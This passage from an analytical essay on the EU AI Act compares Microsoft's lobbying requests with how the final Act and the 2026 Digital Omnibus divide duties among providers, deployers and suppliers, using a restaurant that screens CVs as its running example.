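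The imbalance grew in 2023, when companies and trade associations had 185 of the 277 recorded meetings, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, published that November. Microsoft had also changed its position by then. In a paper of 13 October 2023, it accepted rules for general-purpose models if they covered "only the most capable category". News of a similar tiered approach broke four days later, and Corporate Europe Observatory took this as a sign that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the negotiations.

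The group concluded that the lobbying had largely worked. Its records show that large companies had better access than most, which matters in itself, but cannot show how much that access changed the law. The Council moved towards the industry's position on general-purpose AI in late 2021 and away from it in May 2022, although companies lobbied throughout.

*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 responses to the Commission's 2020 White Paper from organisations based in the EU or with offices there. The responses predate the draft Act. Respondents rated, from 1 to 5, the importance of mandatory requirements on subjects such as training data, record-keeping and human oversight. Businesses averaged 4.18, compared with 4.54 for academic institutions and 4.72 for NGOs. Technology companies averaged 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, but the difference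 was not statistically significant.

Businesses therefore wanted less regulation than the other groups but still rated the requirements as important, which fits Microsoft's general support for the Act. But the scores that Tallberg and colleagues compared cannot settle the later dispute, because a company could give human oversight a 5 and still expect its customers to provide it.

### What divided the two sides

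BSA and Edwards both relied on the principle that duties should fall on whoever can best reduce a given risk. BSA took it from the Commission's White Paper, and it underlies Edwards's objection to placing duties on deployers without access to the model. BSA would have given all of the provider's duties to the company that decides what a system is for, but Edwards wanted the law to determine which duties each company should carry alone and which it should share. Edwards pointed to courts that were already dividing responsibility for data protection in this way. This approach is more complicated, but it avoids making a deployer such as a restaurant responsible for a model it cannot inspect.

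They also disagreed about whether lawmakers can regulate a tool without a fixed purpose before knowing how people will use it. Microsoft, Google and BSA thought the high-risk rules should apply only once a tool is put to a high-risk use. Edwards accepted that nobody can judge the overall risk of such a tool in the abstract, since the same facial recognition system might check people entering a prison or track shoppers for advertising. But if the system is worse at recognising people with darker skin, the supplier can test for that fault before knowing who will buy the system.

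## What the final Act did with each request

Microsoft got the word "deployer", a binding rule for suppliers and softer requirements for high-risk systems, but not a new legal role for deployers. Post-market monitoring stayed with the provider. The EU also added duties for the makers of general-purpose models, which Microsoft had opposed in 2022. Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (Council of the EU, 2024) handled the requests as follows.

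| What Microsoft asked for | What the final Act does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A "deployer" role | Article 3(4) renames the draft's "user" | The word, but no new role |
| Technology suppliers in the articles | Article 25(4) requires a written agreement on information and help | Mostly granted |
| Accountability close to the people affected | Articles 26 and 27 give deployers more duties | Partly granted |
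| Outcomes and processes instead of prescriptive rules | Articles 10(3) and 14(4) have softer wording | Partly granted |
| Monitoring closest to the use | Article 72 leaves it with the provider, and deployers must help | Mostly refused |

### Deployers

Article 3(4) defines a deployer as a person or organisation "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. Microsoft seems to have meant a broader role that included companies that combine several suppliers' services into a final system. Under the final Act, a company that builds a model into its own AI system is a "downstream provider", and it has all of a provider's duties if the system is high-risk. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (Fabiano, 2025) lists providers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers, distributors and product manufacturers as the six kinds of operator, but not technology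 suppliers.

The final Act gives deployers more duties than the draft gave users. Under Article 26, they must assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers must also inform people, including job applicants, if an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. Applicants, who had no role in the draft, can complain to the authorities and can ask for an explanation if a decision based mainly on the system's output seriously affects them.

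Article 27 goes further for some deployers. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems. Companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance must do the same. They all have to describe who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, who will oversee the system and how people can complain, and then notify the authorities of the results. This is very close to Microsoft's idea of placing accountability close to the citizens affected, but ordinary private employers are exempt.

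Microsoft had asked for stronger safeguards on police use of facial recognition, and the Act also gives police new duties as deployers. If they use facial recognition on recorded footage to search for a suspect, they generally need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority within 48 hours at the latest. They must also document each use and report annually.

### Suppliers and changes of purpose

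Recital 60 of the draft only encouraged suppliers to cooperate. Article 25(4) of the final Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of tools, services or components to specify "by written agreement" the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

This is the closest match to anything Microsoft requested. But the two companies still have to negotiate the agreement, and a recruitment firm with 20 employees has little bargaining power against a cloud company. In 2023, the European Parliament wanted unfair terms imposed on small firms to be unenforceable. The final Act instead lets the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing AI, publish voluntary model contract terms.

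Article 25(1)(c) closes the gap in the draft's rules on changes of purpose. A company now becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of a system "which has not been classified as high-risk" in a way that makes it high-risk. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system but must cooperate and supply information and reasonable technical access.

Article 25(2) has a large exception. The original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one, which a cautious supplier could probably do with one sentence in its standard terms. The exception covers only Article 25(2), so a customer could argue that the supplier must still make a written agreement under Article 25(4). But a supplier that has forbidden the use is unlikely to offer one, and the two paragraphs are hard to reconcile.

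### The restaurant under the final Act

Suppose a vendor sells its text analytics service for recruitment, and the restaurant from Microsoft's example buys it to screen CVs. As the provider, the vendor must test and document the system, assess its conformity and write the instructions. The restaurant is the deployer, so it must follow those instructions, have a competent person oversee the shortlist and tell applicants that it uses the system. This division is sensible and close to what the draft would have required.

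If the vendor sells a general service, and the restaurant uses it first for customer reviews and then for CVs, the restaurant most likely becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(c). It is also the deployer because it uses the system. It needs a risk management process, a technical file, a conformity assessment and a CE mark for software it did not write. Small companies can use a simplified form for the technical file, but they cannot learn from it what was in the training data.

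A court deciding whether a restaurant had "modified" a system's intended purpose would probably look at what the restaurant did with the tool. The owner might object that they modified nothing, since the intended purpose depends on what the provider's documents state and running CVs through the service does not change those. However, Article 25(1) expressly applies to deployers, and it would achieve little if they could avoid it by leaving the provider's documents unchanged.

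Microsoft wanted the company closest to the applicants to be accountable, and in this case the restaurant is. But the result is closer to BSA's proposal than to a modest deployer role, because the restaurant has the full duties of a provider. If the vendor has ruled out high-risk uses, the restaurant may have to meet those duties without the vendor's help.

Article 6(3) offers a possible way out. An Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

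- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work a person has already completed
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- it does preparatory work for an assessment

Even if searching CVs for key words counts as preparatory work, the exemption never applies to a system that "performs profiling of natural persons". The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, including their performance at work. Software that picks out applicants with the right skills almost certainly does this, so the restaurant in Microsoft's example, which wants a shortlist, should assume that the exemption is unavailable. The exemption could still cover software that only converts CVs to a common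 layout, since that probably isn't profiling.

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before sale and register the system. This works well enough for a vendor that sells a recruitment tool. But if the restaurant repurposes a general tool and the exemption applies, the tool never becomes high-risk, so the restaurant never becomes its provider under Article 25. It is then unclear who has to write the assessment.

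### Softer requirements

Microsoft and the trade associations all criticised the draft's requirement that training data be "free of errors and complete". Article 10(3) of the final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible" and in view of the system's purpose. It also requires the data to be "sufficiently representative", where the draft said "representative".

The wording on human oversight changed in a similar way. The draft required the people overseeing a system to be able to "fully understand" its capacities and limitations. Under Article 14(4) of the final Act, they must be able to "properly understand" the relevant ones, "as appropriate and proportionate". The change is reasonable, because even the engineers who build a large language model don't fully understand it.

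Article 9(3) is a less noticeable addition but may matter more to Microsoft's argument. It limits the provider's risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The vendor of a recruitment tool therefore has to deal with software that misreads unusual CVs and warn customers about badly chosen keywords, but it does not have to prevent every bad choice a restaurant manager might make. This applies Microsoft's "best suited" test to one of the provider's main duties.

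But legislators did not adopt the outcome Microsoft had suggested, a similar quality of service for different demographic groups. Providers must check their data for bias and take appropriate measures against it. Their instructions must also describe, "when appropriate", how the system performs for particular groups. A vendor might therefore have to tell the restaurant that its tool works worse on CVs by people writing in a second language. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no numerical limit on how much worse the tool may be. On data, the final wording is much closer to CIPL's "best efforts" than to Microsoft's proposal.

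Microsoft's objection to official inspections partly succeeded. Under Article 74, authorities still get full access to the training and testing data of high-risk systems. They can see source code only if they need it to assess conformity and have exhausted other methods of checking, or found them insufficient.

### Monitoring

Despite Microsoft's request, the final Act makes the provider responsible for the post-market monitoring system (Article 72), which it defines as activities "carried out by providers" (Article 3(25)).

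Deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and, "where relevant", pass information to the provider. If they find a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination in hiring could count. The Act keeps the provider's 15-day limit for reporting to the authorities but shortens it to 10 days after a death and two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

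This is close to the shared monitoring that Microsoft's own reasons supported. But "where relevant" is vague, and a restaurant that doesn't know what the vendor is looking for may report nothing.

### Rules for the models themselves

Chapter V, which covers general-purpose AI models, departs furthest from regulating AI by how it is used. A model's maker has duties even if no customer uses the model for anything high-risk.

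Under Article 53, the maker of such a model must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to comply with the Act
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Makers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless their models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Article 51 presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, and a maker can argue that its model is an exception. Article 55 requires makers of models with systemic risk to test them, including with deliberate attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious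 incidents, and protect the models from theft and tampering.

These rules partly answer the complaint by Edwards and others that small firms would carry responsibility for models they could not inspect. A recruitment company that builds on a language model now has a right to information about it. A restaurant that repurposes a finished service benefits less, because the model's maker owes the information to companies that integrate the model into a system. An authority that is investigating the restaurant and cannot get information about the model can ask the AI Office to obtain it.

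The EU institutions took two years to reach this position. In November 2021, the Council's Slovenian presidency proposed leaving general-purpose systems outside the Act until somebody gave them a regulated purpose. In May 2022, the French presidency instead proposed applying several of the high-risk requirements to the makers of these systems. In the version that governments agreed in December 2022, the Commission would first have worked out how the requirements should apply, and makers that ruled out all high-risk uses would have been exempt.

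ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In June 2023, the Parliament adopted a position with separate duties for "foundation models", regardless of how they were used. Microsoft wrote soon afterwards in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* that the people who "design and operate AI systems" had to be subject to the rule of law. By October, it accepted rules for only the most capable models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models that November and preferred codes of conduct. In December, the negotiators agreed on two levels of duties, with basic ones for nearly all general-purpose models and extra ones for those with systemic risk. Microsoft's October position matches only the upper level.

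### The rules since 2024

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. In January 2025, Microsoft was still asking for clarity about developers' responsibilities. In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply with the duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. Microsoft signed the code, and Meta refused to.

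The high-risk rules have taken longer. Article 6(5) gave the Commission until February 2026 to publish guidelines on classification, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, but it missed the deadline. The technical standards were also late, as were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

The EU therefore postponed the high-risk rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, became law on 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of those rules were due to apply. The rules for Annex III systems, including recruitment tools, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, neither the restaurant nor its vendor has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements.

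If a vendor lawfully sells a recruitment system before December 2027, the Act will not apply to that type of system until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers operators in general, including customers that deploy the system. This gives vendors a reason to launch early, although online services change so often that many will probably lose the exemption. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not the designs change.

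The Omnibus also changed the division of duties that Microsoft had complained about:

- **Help from the original provider.** Where a customer turns a system into a high-risk one, the help now expressly includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The exception for providers that ruled out high-risk uses remains.
- **Written agreements.** Article 25(4) now names AI models among the things that suppliers provide.
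- **Fines.** Companies that breach either rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.
- **Guidance.** The Commission must issue guidelines on the duties in both Article 25 and Article 26. For monitoring, it will publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027, instead of a binding one.
- **Bias checks.** Deployers may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union gave the reason that deployers' own actions can cause bias, which Microsoft had argued in 2021.

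These changes make suppliers' duties more specific and easier to enforce. They also make the exception more valuable, because a supplier that rules out high-risk uses now avoids a longer list of tasks and a possible fine.

### Agreement and influence

Several of Microsoft's requests match the final text, but that does not show that Microsoft caused the changes. For example, Microsoft wanted the Act to use "deployer" instead of "user", but so did Google, BSA and Edwards, and the Commission had already used "deployer" in its 2020 White Paper. The governments' agreed text of December 2022 still had "user", and the Parliament made the change in its 2023 position.

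Governments had also noticed problems with the draft independently. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021) collects comments that seventeen of them made on its first 29 articles in autumn 2021. Belgium asked who would be responsible for reducing a system's risks: "The user, the developer, the supplier"? It also asked whether companies could settle this by contract, and warned that "all responsibilities" might then pass to the user.

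Belgium commented after Microsoft had sent its response, so the timing doesn't rule out influence. But its concern was nearly the opposite of Microsoft's. Microsoft thought the draft placed too few obligations on customers, while Belgium feared that customers would bear all of them. Either concern could lead a legislator to write much the same article about the AI value chain.

The softer data requirement has even more possible sources, since nearly every industry submission asked for it. Microsoft more plausibly influenced the rules on suppliers, because it specifically asked to move recital 60 into the articles. But Mozilla and Edwards also wanted duties shared along the supply chain, and the requirement for a written agreement came from the Parliament's 2023 text. Showing that Microsoft caused any of these changes would require drafts or correspondence linking its proposals to particular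 amendments.
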